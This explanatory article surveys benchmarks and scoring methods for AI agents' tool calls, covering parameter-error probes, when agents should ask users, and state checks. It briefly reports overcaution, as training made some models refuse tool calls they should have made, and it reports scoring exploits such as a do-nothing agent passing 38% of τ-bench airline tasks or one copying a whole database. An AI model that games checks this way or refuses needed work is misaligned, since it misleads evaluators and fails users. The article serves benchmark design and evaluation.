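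To improve training, the researchers had a model answer requests that had no reference answers, then added only the answers with high probe scores to its training data. Across five small models and seven benchmarks, this raised average exact match from 51.6% to 59.6%. Adding all the answers raised it to only 53.9%, so most of the gain came from filtering with the probe.

It can also choose between several versions of a call. On ParamBench, this raised a trained Qwen3-14B's score from 35.8% to 44.4%, above GPT-5.4's 41.3%. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had trained on hundreds of similar instances, while GPT-5.4 was given only three examples. The gain from choosing between calls also varied between runs, from 3.4 to 10.2 points for Qwen3-8B.

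The probe's main limitation is that it transfers poorly. On NESTFUL, its AUC fell to 0.770 for Qwen3-8B and 0.711 for Llama 3.1 8B, so each new domain needs its own probe and its own set of correct answers. The probe may transfer poorly because it partly learns which parameters are usually hard. It could then give every `Key` a low score and every `DBInstanceId` a high one without detecting whether a particular value is right. Measuring the AUC separately for each parameter would test this.

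In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found similar limits with probes that read the hidden state after the model had written the whole call. They tested 18 open models on BFCL and some of them on a second dataset. Wrong values were slightly harder to detect than errors in general. Probes trained to detect wrong values on one dataset and tested on the other reached a peak AUC of about 0.70 to 0.75.

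Even within one dataset, a probe with a good AUC can raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of the faulty calls, the probes also flagged about 34% of the correct calls from models with 70 billion parameters and 50–60% of those from models with about eight billion.

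## Parameter values the user implies, and when the agent should ask

Suppose a user writes, "Book a table at Da Mario for Friday at eight." The booking tool also requires the number of guests, which depends on the user and isn't in any documentation or search result. The user may have mentioned earlier that his sister is visiting on Friday, or his calendar may list who is coming. If neither source helps, the agent has to guess, ask or leave the table unbooked.

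### Information spread over a conversation

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, introduced WildToolBench to test agents on conversations that resemble real ones. The researchers, most of them at Tencent, studied a large collection of user logs and found three habits that make requests hard to handle:

- Users put several small requests into one message, such as the weather in a few cities together with a travel plan.
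- They leave out information that came up earlier in the conversation.
- They switch between giving tasks, following up, explaining themselves and chatting.

Language models wrote the test scenarios, using samples from the logs as examples so that the scenarios would resemble real conversations without revealing anyone's data. Other models then played the user and the assistant, with tools from a collection of about 1,600 public APIs. Annotators checked every tool call by hand and recorded the correct ones as the reference.

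WildToolBench has 256 scenarios with four tasks each, or 1,024 tasks. They divide evenly into tasks that require one call, several calls, no call, or a question to the user. Information goes missing in three ways, shown here with made-up examples:

| Type | What the agent has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial information | A value from an earlier message | "And on Sunday?" after a question about the weather in Porto |
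| Reference | What a pronoun or an omitted subject stands for | "Book a table there" |
| Long-range dependency | A value from more than two turns back | "Send it to my office", when the address came up at the start |

Long-range dependencies were the hardest. No model got more than half of these tasks right, and most scored between 30% and 45%. OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Thinking were good at partial information. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on references. It also did best on tasks with several calls, at 43.8%, but its score fell to 25% when some of those calls could run at the same time and others had to wait.

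### Why so few whole sessions succeed

None of the 57 models completed all four tasks in more than 15% of the scenarios. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of five models got right at each position in the conversation. The last two columns compare the share of fully correct sessions with the share we would expect if the four results were independent.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Expected sessions | Actual sessions |
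|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 9.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1 | 57.8 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 9.6 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The session scores are slightly higher than they would be if success on each task were independent, so they're low mainly because four moderate success rates multiply to a small number. A model would need a success rate of about 84% on each task to complete half of the sessions. The 15% session score therefore adds little information beyond the task scores, the best of which was 61%.

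The fall from the first task to the fourth is more informative. The first task can't depend on anything said earlier, and Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to later tasks needing more information from earlier in the conversation. The mix of task types may also differ between positions.

Accuracy also fell, by as much as 30%, as the type of task changed more often within a conversation. One suggested reason is that models tend to repeat what they have just done, such as calling a tool again when the user only wants an explanation. But the researchers point out that conversations with more changes also contain harder requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching tasks.

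GPT-5 completed fewer sessions than GPT-4o and even the eight-billion-parameter ToolACE2-8B. Redundant calls made up 32% of its errors, the highest share among the 16 models in the main results. The scoring program follows each call through a tree of permitted sequences and stops when a call isn't in the tree. An extra lookup can therefore fail a task that the user would consider finished, which may explain some of GPT-5's failures.

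The newest models in that test are from 2025. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on 2,620 conversations with three requests each. The best agent fulfilled 69.6% of the requests, but fulfilled all three in only 39.8% of the conversations. If success on each request were independent of the others, that figure would be about 34%. These results aren't comparable with WildToolBench's, because a language model judged whether each answer met the user's need, and the conversations were shorter.

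All nine models did worse on both follow-up requests than on the first, even though it was deliberately vague. Getting the missing details from the user was apparently not the hardest part of these conversations.

### Values that change midway

Users also correct themselves, and they often make short requests. *HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for phone assistants built from the functions of popular apps and anonymised user logs. In those logs, 76% of requests had fewer than ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so an assistant often has to collect the details afterwards.

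In one conversation, a user wants a train ticket from Grand Central Station. The assistant asks for the destination, the date and the type of seat, and the user gives Boston South Station, 10 April and second class. HammerBench varies this conversation in several ways:

- The user first names Washington Union Station, then apologises and says Boston. The assistant has made no call yet, so it should search only for Boston.
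- After the search, the user also wants to see trains to Hoboken Terminal. The assistant should search again with the new destination and keep the other three values.
- The user abandons the ticket and asks for an alarm. The assistant should end the ticket search instead of treating the message as an answer to its last question.
- Asked for the date, the user refers to the time mentioned on Facebook. The assistant has to find the post.

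A parameter value can still be uncertain after the agent looks up what the user referred to. In the Facebook post, a friend proposes going out "around April 10th" and wants to discuss it. An assistant can reasonably search for trains on 10 April, but it should confirm the date before buying a ticket.

In another 2,310 conversations, the number of values the assistant requests may differ from the number the user gives. The assistant may ask for three values and receive one, or ask for one and receive three. It then has to remember which values are still missing.

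Wang and colleagues tested ten models at each turn of the conversation to see where a call first went wrong. Errors in parameter names, where the model left out a parameter or added one that didn't belong, were a major source of failure across the different kinds of conversation. These errors can occur even when the model has understood every value. Models also had difficulty with changed values and references to outside information.

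### Calendars, messages and profiles

*ASTRA-bench* (Xiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,413 scenarios about four protagonists whose circumstances change over time. According to *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test trained agents, the tasks involve email, calendars, messages and contacts, and the score measures how closely a run matches a set of reference milestones. Because circumstances change, an agent searching years of messages and appointments has to find values that are still current. If a contact has moved house, for example, an old message may contain the previous address, and the agent has to look for a later one.

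Preferences are harder to use than addresses because they suggest a value without determining it. In *KnowU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, each user has a hidden profile with preferences, such as shopping platforms and food choices, that determine how the agent should resolve an ambiguous request. *UserToolBench* (2026) also hides the profile from the agent but gives it to the program that writes the reference calls, so the agent can match those calls only if earlier requests reveal enough about the user. *P-ContextBench* (2026) scatters personal facts across logs from several apps and checks that the hidden facts can be recovered from those logs.

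One person's preferences can also conflict between contexts. A traveller might want the cheapest hotel on a family holiday and the one nearest the office on a work trip. *SimGuide* (2026) describes 47 planning tasks for nine synthetic users, each with two to five contexts, in which a plan that suits one context can violate another. The published tasks are flawed because 20 of the 47 descriptions end with a note on how an agent that ignored the context would fail, and several notes name the relevant constraint. An agent that saw these notes could copy the constraint without knowing anything about the user.

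Giving an agent the user's profile doesn't necessarily change what it does. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of users, GPT-6 Astra repeated 296 cases with the profile visible. It wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older users, but the outcome changed in only ten of the 144 cases that required an action. The profiles may not have contained the details those actions required, in which case the agent would still have had to ask.

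### Infer, ask or decline

Let *q* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess to the user, and *c* the cost of a question. On average, guessing costs *qL*, so the agent should ask when

*qL* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > *c* / *L*

Suppose the user's time is worth one cent a second (€36 an hour) and a question takes ten seconds to read and answer. In the first case, the user wants restaurant suggestions but hasn't named a neighbourhood, and the agent would guess the one he is in. In the second, the agent is about to buy a non-refundable €400 flight and has inferred the date from the conversation.

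| | Restaurant search | Non-refundable flight |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong guess, *q* | 30% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrong guess, *L* | €0.20 (20 seconds) | €400 |
| Average cost of guessing, *qL* | €0.06 | €20 |
| Cost of a question, *c* | €0.10 | €0.10 |
| Better choice | Search | Ask |
| Ask if *q* is above | 50% | 0.025% |

The agent should ask about the flight date but guess the neighbourhood, even though it is much more confident about the date. It should buy the ticket without asking only if it is more than 99.975% confident of the date.

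The rule holds only if the user's answer removes all doubt. If a chance *r* of error remains after the answer, the agent should ask when (*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*. Checking the calendar may also be less trouble than asking, so the agent should usually do that first. The value of *c* isn't constant, because a fifth question annoys a user more than the first.

The agent should decline a task if it can't get a value it needs and a guess would do more harm than leaving the task undone. For example, an agent booking a flight should ask for a missing passport number. If the user can't provide it, the agent should leave the flight unbooked, since a made-up number is almost certain to be wrong. The agent should also decline when no available tool can do the task, whatever the user answers.

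*RealControlBench* cites two methods for handling this trade-off in agents. The method by Dong and colleagues (2026) weighs the expected benefit of a question against the user's effort. The one by Suri and colleagues (2026) estimates the uncertainty about each parameter to choose the most informative question and decide when to stop asking.

### Tests of the decision

In early tests, models rarely asked for missing information when they should have. NoisyToolBench, a hand-built set of imperfect requests from 2024, showed that models tended to make up missing values. The same year, other researchers took existing test items and removed either details from the request or the necessary tool from the list. Leading models often tried to call a tool anyway, but they did better when the prompt told them to check first whether they had enough information and a suitable tool.

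*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) used 3,652 multiple-choice items to test whether a model correctly chooses to call a tool, ask a question, say that it can't help, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every item requires data that the model doesn't have. To create an item where asking is correct, a program took a request from BFCL and chose one of the tool's required parameters. A language model then rewrote the request without that parameter's value. The program used only tools with at least two required parameters, so that the rewritten request would still contain something specific.

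On a 300-item subset of When2Call, GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1 score of three OpenAI models, 64.6 out of 100, followed by GPT-4o with 61.3. GPT-4o did much better on BFCL's Irrelevance category, scoring 83.8% to GPT-4 Turbo's 35.6%. That category tests only whether a model refrains from calling an unsuitable tool, while When2Call also tests what the model does instead. Several open models asked correctly in more than half of the cases that required a question, but they still often called the tool with an invented value.

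Training can fix this at the expense of ordinary tool use. Ross and colleagues trained two small models on similar items and compared their scores before and after:

| Model and training | When2Call, F1 | BFCL calls correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary tool training | 29.7 | 57.9% |
| 4B, with correct answers added | 48.1 | 51.7% |
| 4B, with pairs of better and worse answers | 51.0 | 54.0% |
| 8B, ordinary tool training | 31.9 | 62.2% |
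| 8B, with correct answers added | 49.4 | 57.5% |
| 8B, with pairs of better and worse answers | 52.4 | 62.5% |

Training on correct answers alone made the models too cautious, so they sometimes failed to call a tool when they should have. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect responses avoided this for the larger model and reduced it for the smaller one. Some of the remaining errors may come from the data, as a manual check found that only 92% of the questions and 94% of the answers were of good quality.

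All these scores are for models from 2024, but the test is still in use. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives When2Call a weight of 10% in its Decision Index v2.1. The index is mainly for models that choose from a fixed set of options and give each a probability. If *p* is the probability of the chosen option, and *a* is 1 when that option is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one item is

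50 × (1 + *a* − (*p* − *a*)²)

A wrong choice scores 9.5 if made with 90% confidence and 32 if made with 60% confidence. This scoring is equivalent to letting the model act only when its confidence *p* is above a threshold, passing the case on otherwise, and averaging the payoff over every threshold.

In the rule for asking, that threshold is 1 − *c* / *L*, which is 50% for the restaurant search and 99.975% for the flight. The average gives only 1% of its weight to thresholds above 99%, so a model could score well on the index and still be so overconfident that it buys flights when it should ask.

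BFCL's 200 missing-parameter conversations test the decision in a longer exchange. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) describes them as variants of the base conversations, so comparing the two shows how much the missing value hurts performance. But Ross and colleagues point out that BFCL checks only whether the agent made a call. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that asks for the missing value from one that refuses to help at that turn.

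In ToolTurns, the agent can ask a simulated user for missing details. In one of Gholami and colleagues' examples, the user has heard about a big game and wants to know the date, but doesn't name the sport or the team. The simulated user has the Los Angeles Lakers, basketball and October in mind, and reveals these details when the agent asks for them. Asking about the sport also helps the agent choose among its 48 functions. The judge receives the request, the conversation and the tool results, but apparently not the withheld details, so an agent that guessed a different team could still pass.

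Asking the user a question helps only if the agent then uses the answer. *RealControlBench* tested this with Qwen3-8B, comparing an ordinary prompt with a method that alters the model's internal activations. The altered model scored slightly higher on choosing between calling a tool, asking the user and declining (42.0% compared with 40.5%). But it succeeded in only 16.3% of the follow-ups, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model.

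### When an inference counts as a hallucination

The reference call in BFCL's Ottawa weather task contains the city's coordinates, so an agent that asked the user for them would fail. *Task-Aware Calibration* (2026), which uses When2Call to test a method for choosing a model's output, includes the instruction "If the question lacks required parameters, ask a follow-up question" in its prompt. Read literally, this would require the agent to ask for Ottawa's coordinates.

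When2Call's construction can create the same problem. Suppose a user requests a table for two "for our anniversary", and the language model drops "for two" when it rewrites the request. The correct answer is now to ask, because the program removed the number of guests, but most people would still infer two. An agent that booked for two would get no credit, and its call would count as a parameter hallucination.

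*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) shows how such labels affect a comparison of models. In its tests of six models, a cautious model asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, but missed some calls it should have made. A bolder one chose the most plausible meaning, which helped when the correct response was a call and hurt when it was a question. The bolder model would probably have ranked higher on a test with fewer ambiguous cases, even if its decisions were no better.

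WildToolBench's error counts show a similar contrast. Refusals made up 25% of Gemini 2.0 Thinking's errors and 4% of Grok 4's, while wrong tool choices made up 8% of Gemini's errors and 24% of Grok 4's. Grok 4 did worse on tasks where the agent should ask a question, getting 34% correct compared with Gemini's 52%.

Part of the dispute disappears once a benchmark specifies what the agent can see. The request for a table at Da Mario has different correct responses depending on the evidence:

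| Evidence about the number of guests | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The user wrote earlier, "It's just me and my sister on Friday" | Book for two |
| The calendar entry for Friday at eight names two friends | Book for three |
| The user's last five bookings were for two | Disputed |
| None | Ask |
| None, and the user can't reply | Don't book |

Whether the agent should rely on the five past bookings depends on how much a wrong guess would cost. Booking for two is sensible if the restaurant lets guests change the number for free, but the agent should ask if it charges €50 for each empty seat. A task that doesn't mention the cancellation terms has no single correct answer, and its label reflects the annotator's own view of how readily an assistant should act without asking.

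To settle such cases, a task has to specify which records the agent may use, the consequences of a wrong booking, and whether the user is available to answer. It could also give the agent an explicit rule, such as "Never infer the number of guests from past bookings," but this makes the task easier because the agent only has to follow the rule. Stating the consequences instead leaves the agent to weigh the evidence and decide.

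The benchmark also needs an estimate of *q*. One way to get it is to show ten people exactly what the agent sees and ask each for the missing value. If all ten write "two", the agent should be able to infer it. If six write "two" and four write "four", the best guess has about a 40% chance of being wrong, and whether the agent should ask depends on the stated penalties.

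## Scoring when more than one call or answer is right

When a task leaves the agent something to work out, two agents can do it differently and both be right. Suppose a user writes, "Book me a hotel for the night of 13 May, within 1 km of the venue, with breakfast, for at most €160." In the longer version of the Lisbon list, hotel A (€140, 0.6 km) and hotel D (€155, 0.4 km) both qualify. One agent might search for "Lisbon" and another for "Lisboa", and one might filter in the search while another reads every hotel's record. If the benchmark's reference solution is a search for "Lisbon" and a booking of A, a strict comparison would reject every other version.

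Benchmarks use four main kinds of scoring rule, and each makes different mistakes:

| Scoring rule | Good work it can reject | Bad work it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a reference call | Other wordings, routes and hotels | Calls that repeat an error in the reference |
| Matching with equivalences | Other routes and hotels | Calls that only look equivalent |
| State check | A booking of another suitable hotel | A false report to the user, or no work at all |
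| Criteria judged by a model | Work that the judge misreads | Work that the judge misreads, or that fails a need missing from the criteria |

### ComplexEval, step by step

ComplexEval, the program that scores ComplexFuncBench, matches calls with equivalences. Each time the model writes one or more calls, the program compares them with the reference calls due at that point:

1. Format check: the function must exist, the required parameters must be there, and their types must be right. If not, the model gets a specific error message and can try again.
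2. Pairing: the program decides which reference call to compare each of the model's calls with.
3. Matching: it accepts a pair if the two calls are identical, if they return the same response, or if GPT-4o judges them equivalent.
4. Update: for each accepted call, the model receives the recorded result of the reference call. The program then adds the reference calls for the next step.

The program has to pair calls because a model can write several at once, in any order. The program writes each call as a single string, and an embedding model turns the string into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The program then chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity.

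Suppose a user wants hotels in New York and Newark. The similarities here are made up:

| | Reference: "New York" | Reference: "Newark, New Jersey" |
|---|---|---|
| Model: "NY" | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Model: "Newark" | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A program that matched the most similar pair first would pair "Newark" with "New York", leaving "NY" with "Newark, New Jersey", for a total similarity of 1.71. The correct pairing has a total of 1.78. Trying both pairings is easy with two calls, but ten calls have more than 3.6 million possible pairings.

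The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It treats dissimilarity (here, 1 minus the similarity) as a cost. It subtracts the smallest cost in each row from that row, then does the same for each column:

```
costs            after rows       after columns
0.12  0.20       0     0.08       0     0.07
0.09  0.10       0     0.01       0     0
```

Every pairing uses one number from each row and each column, so the subtractions lower every pairing's total by the same amount and don't change which total is lowest. The zeros on the diagonal now give a complete pairing with a total of zero, which matches "NY" with "New York" and "Newark" with "Newark, New Jersey". When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm adjusts the numbers further until they do.

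"NY" and "New York" aren't identical, so the program compares the two searches' results. If the results differ, GPT-4o decides whether the values are equivalent, and its instructions list this pair as an example of values that are.

The same instructions, which treat "Narita International Airport" and "Tokyo Narita International Airport" as equivalent, could also produce a wrong match. Suppose the reference call looks up "Melbourne Airport" for a taxi, and the model looks up "Melbourne International Airport", which in the tool's data is an airport in Florida. These names seem as close as the two Narita names. If GPT-4o accepted the call, the model would receive the Australian airport's details from the reference, and no later step would reveal the mistake.

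Two other instructions carry similar risks. One treats a place name with and without its country as equivalent, which can confuse Sydney, Canada, with Sydney, Australia. The other uses `add(1, 2)` and `add(2, 1)` as an example of parameters in a different order. Order doesn't matter for addition, but swapping a flight's origin and destination reverses the trip.

Comparing responses can mark a wrong call as correct. If every hotel near the venue serves breakfast, a search that omits the breakfast filter returns the same list as one that includes it, so it counts as correct. Zhong and colleagues don't report how often ComplexEval's verdicts agree with a human's.

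GPT-4o also rates the model's final answer from 0 to 2 for completeness and for correctness, separately from the calls. An agent can make the right calls and still give an incomplete answer. When GPT-4o was itself tested, it had almost the highest success rate on the calls but the least complete answers of the closed models, scoring 1.66 compared with 1.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### State checks and the agent that does nothing

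Because a state check examines only the final database, any sequence of calls that produces the right booking counts as correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can go wrong in a review of ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, the scoring could misjudge whether the agent had succeeded. Seven also had tasks that an agent could pass without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it.

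In τ-bench, an agent that did nothing but return empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the original one. The GPT-4o agent that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison passed fewer of the airline tasks, 35%.

An agent that looks up the ticket, applies the policy and refuses has earned its points, so not every airline score is 38 points too high. But the state check can't distinguish that agent from one that does nothing. Reporting results on these 19 airline tasks separately would at least show how much of a score could come from inaction.

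Zhu and colleagues found a smaller flaw in how τ-bench checks what the agent tells the customer. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the program only checks whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database, so an agent that copied out the whole database would pass.

Some of the reference outcomes were also wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26 tasks, lists faults such as wrong passenger details, cancellations that the policy forbids, and dates that have already passed. The earlier scores of 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 30% for GPT-5 are for all 50 tasks.

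*SABER* (2025), a study of how to prevent harmful actions by agents, came with a corrected version of τ-bench called τ-Bench Verified. One fault it describes is a retail instruction to pay "with the credit card" when the customer has several cards on file. Sierra also corrected the airline, retail and telecom tasks when it released τ³-bench, using an audit from Amazon and fixes from Anthropic, among others.

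Even with corrected reference outcomes, an agent that does nothing can pass unless the scoring also checks that it looked up the relevant facts, as SOPBench does, or that it gave the customer the right answer.

### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's ThinkingBox avoids some of these problems by checking more records. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. An agent could confirm the request without saving it, and the guest would find out at check-in. To pass, the agent has to add the preference to the booking, close the support ticket with the right resolution, and tell the guest that the preference is subject to availability. A language model checks the last requirement with a yes-or-no question.

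Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe the full benchmark of 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. A task can have several checks, each worth 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the verdict is their product:

*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

A single failed check therefore fails the task. The main check compares the whole final database with the expected one, so it also detects unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks with business software, detects such changes by comparing snapshots from before and after the run.

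Support tickets make it harder for an agent to pass by doing nothing, because even a refusal can require a ticket update. Reviewers also checked that an agent that did nothing would fail each task. The weakest model, MiniMax-M2.5, passed 0.19% of its attempts, which suggests that agents can earn few points without doing the work.

To find out what the state check adds, Li and colleagues took 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models and applied three weaker checks to them:

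| What the weaker check requires | Failed attempts it would accept |
|---|---|
| The agent signals that it has finished and asks no further question | 84.9% |
| It has also made a call that changes a record | 80.9% |
| Its last tool result also contains no explicit error | 67.2% |

In 43.3% of the failed attempts, the final database contained something extra, such as a duplicate ticket. In 25.4%, something was missing.

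In 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent's final message does not affect the score, so an agent could make the right change, tell the customer that it had failed, and still pass.

The "NY" problem can also recur when database contents are compared exactly. The expected booking for the quiet-room task contains the text "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". If the tool accepts free text, an agent that writes "Quiet room, not near elevators or ice machines" has done what the guest wanted but fails the check.

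### Passing every time

Each model attempted every ThinkingBox task 20 times. If an agent passes a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing all of *k* attempts is

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

For *p* = 80% and *k* = 5, this is 0.8⁵ = 0.328, or about 33%. τ-bench introduced this measure. The similarly named pass@*k* is the chance of at least one success:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

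For the same agent, pass@5 is 99.97%. That measure suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but pass^5 is more useful to an airline whose agent talks directly to customers, because the customers see the failures.

A benchmark's pass^*k* is the average of the pass^*k* values for its tasks. Two agents with the same expected score on a single run can therefore have different pass^*k* scores. An agent that passes every task 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 33%, while one that always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the others has a pass^5 of 80%.

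In practice, *p* is unknown and has to come from the results. Suppose an agent passes a task in 16 of 20 attempts. Using 16/20 for *p* gives 32.8% for five attempts, but this method gives too high an answer on average. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of five attempts that contain only successes:

C(16, 5) / C(20, 5) = 4,368 / 15,504 ≈ 28.2%

For *k* = 20, the choice of method matters even more. A task with 19 successes counts as 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% under the simple method and as zero under the unbiased one. Li and colleagues chose the simple method because it still separates models on hard tasks. But their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, equals the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, so they apparently used the unbiased method for that model. The last column of this table uses the plain share for every model:

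| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 7.5% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on a single attempt, but Claude Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. Kimi-K3 passed more tasks at least once than any other model but was much less consistent. The simulated user's wording also varies between attempts, so the last column partly measures whether an agent copes with different phrasings.

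Running a task repeatedly can't show whether its reference outcome is right. Claude Opus 5 never passed 106 of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 never passed 45, so GPT-5.4 passed at least 61 of those 106 at least once. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5 may have made the same mistake 20 times, or it may have consistently chosen a reasonable outcome that the benchmark doesn't accept. Someone would have to read the attempts to find out.

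### Fixed criteria with an open answer

A benchmark can also specify what a good answer must achieve without naming the answer. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 77 everyday tasks on the live web, such as shopping, planning trips and comparing jobs. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats, and any that meet the criteria are acceptable.

At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task, which average 7.6. They include needs that the user didn't state, such as advice on cold weather for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. The scoring handles three kinds of criterion differently:

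- A program checks anything it can calculate from the answer, such as whether the monthly cost of each flat is correct and within the limit.
- A language model checks factual claims, such as the rent, against the web pages that the agent cites.
- A language model also judges quality, such as whether the recommendation weighs up the user's priorities.

The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the findings from the first two kinds of check and scores each part of the answer from 1 to 5. A task passes if the weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.5% of the tasks.

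Such scores are only as good as the judge. Simple agreement with humans can be misleading, as *ShellBench* (2026), another benchmark of everyday tasks, illustrates. Its judge agreed with human annotators on 250 of 278 yes-or-no decisions, or 89.9%. But the annotators had answered "pass" in 202 of them, so a judge that passed everything would have reached 73%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

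κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the judge and the annotators each answered "pass", chance agreement is 59.6%, so

κ = (0.899 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.75

A judge that always answered "pass" would have a kappa of 0. The ShellBench judge was also more lenient than strict, passing 16% of the criteria that the annotators failed and failing 8% of those they passed. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), which also uses a model to judge daily tasks, reports 80.1% agreement with humans, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was "pass".

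For EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues had two annotators repeat part of the judge's work. They used a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 4 instead of a 5:

| Decision | Sample | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cited page support the claim? | 90 claims | 0.709 | 0.810 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 72 parts of answers | 0.628 | 0.642 |

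The judge's scores agreed with the annotators' scores almost as well as the annotators' scores agreed with each other. That is good evidence for the judge, but even careful annotators differed about how good an answer was. The 72 parts came from only 16 tasks, so agreement may be different on the rest.

The judge was fairly consistent. When it scored the same 77 answers five times, the average ranged only from 85.5% to 86.3%. The average score of a fixed set of answers still fell from 69.0% to 61.4% in 30 days, as prices and other details on the cited pages changed. This drop is reasonable if the score is meant to show whether an answer is still useful, but it means two agents are comparable only if the judge scores them at about the same time.

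Breaking a hard constraint doesn't automatically fail a task in EverydayBench. The judge considers the program's findings but isn't bound by them, because a minor problem, such as a page that won't load, may hardly affect the answer. The same rule applies to a flat that costs more than the user's limit, so the judge would probably lower the score, but the task could still pass. A benchmark that tests filtering would do better to let the program fail the task in such cases.

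### The cost of a unique answer

Many benchmarks avoid the problem by making sure only one answer is right. *LiveAgentBench* (2026), which is built from real users' requests, turned open questions into closed ones with short, unambiguous answers. ThinkingBox leaves out cases with several defensible outcomes, and ComplexFuncBench's annotators deleted search results that left the agent a choice.

Scoring then becomes exact, but the effect on the task depends on how the benchmark's designers make the answer unique. In the request for a hotel under €160, they could delete hotel D. The agent would still have to reject B and C, but not choose between two suitable hotels. If they deleted B and C as well, the agent would only have to copy the ID of hotel A. They could instead keep all four hotels and ask for the cheapest suitable one. The answer would again be A, but the agent would have to filter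 the list and compare prices.

Adding an objective keeps more of the reasoning, but it also changes what the benchmark tests. Real users often don't know whether they would rather save €15 or walk 200 metres less. A good assistant might present both hotels, but a benchmark with only one right answer per task can't give credit for that.

A program can sometimes check an answer exactly without a single reference. COMPASS, for example, uses a solver to find all the feasible trips and accepts any of the best ones. For the Lisbon request, the rule could be:

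```
accept if exactly one new booking exists
      and its dates are 13 to 14 May
      and the hotel is within 1 km of the venue
      and breakfast is included
      and the price is at most 160 euros
      and nothing else in the database has changed
```

This rule accepts both A and D, however the agent reaches them, and rejects B, C, double bookings and an agent that does nothing. It works because the database contains every fact the rule needs. If the user also wanted a hotel "with some character", the benchmark would have to use a judge for that condition or leave it out.

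## Telling a reasoning error from other errors

A scoring rule can show that a booking is wrong, but not whether the agent reasoned badly or reasoned well from bad data.

### One wrong booking, six explanations

Suppose the agent in the original Lisbon task books hotel B, which is €20 cheaper than the right choice, hotel A, but has no breakfast. A state check gives it zero. If the search results list only names, prices and distances, so that the agent has to open each hotel's record to learn about breakfast, at least six explanations fit:

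| Explanation | How the agent ends up booking hotel B |
|---|---|
| It never searched | It remembers B as a cheap hotel near the venue |
| It ignored a result | It opens B's record, but relies on its memory that B serves breakfast |
| It misread the interface | It filters by "breakfast", but the tool expects the code `BB` and ignores anything else |
| It stopped early | It takes the cheapest hotel within 1 km without opening any records |
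| The tool was faulty | B's record is out of date and lists breakfast |
| It reasoned wrongly | It reads every record correctly, but leaves breakfast out when it compares the hotels |

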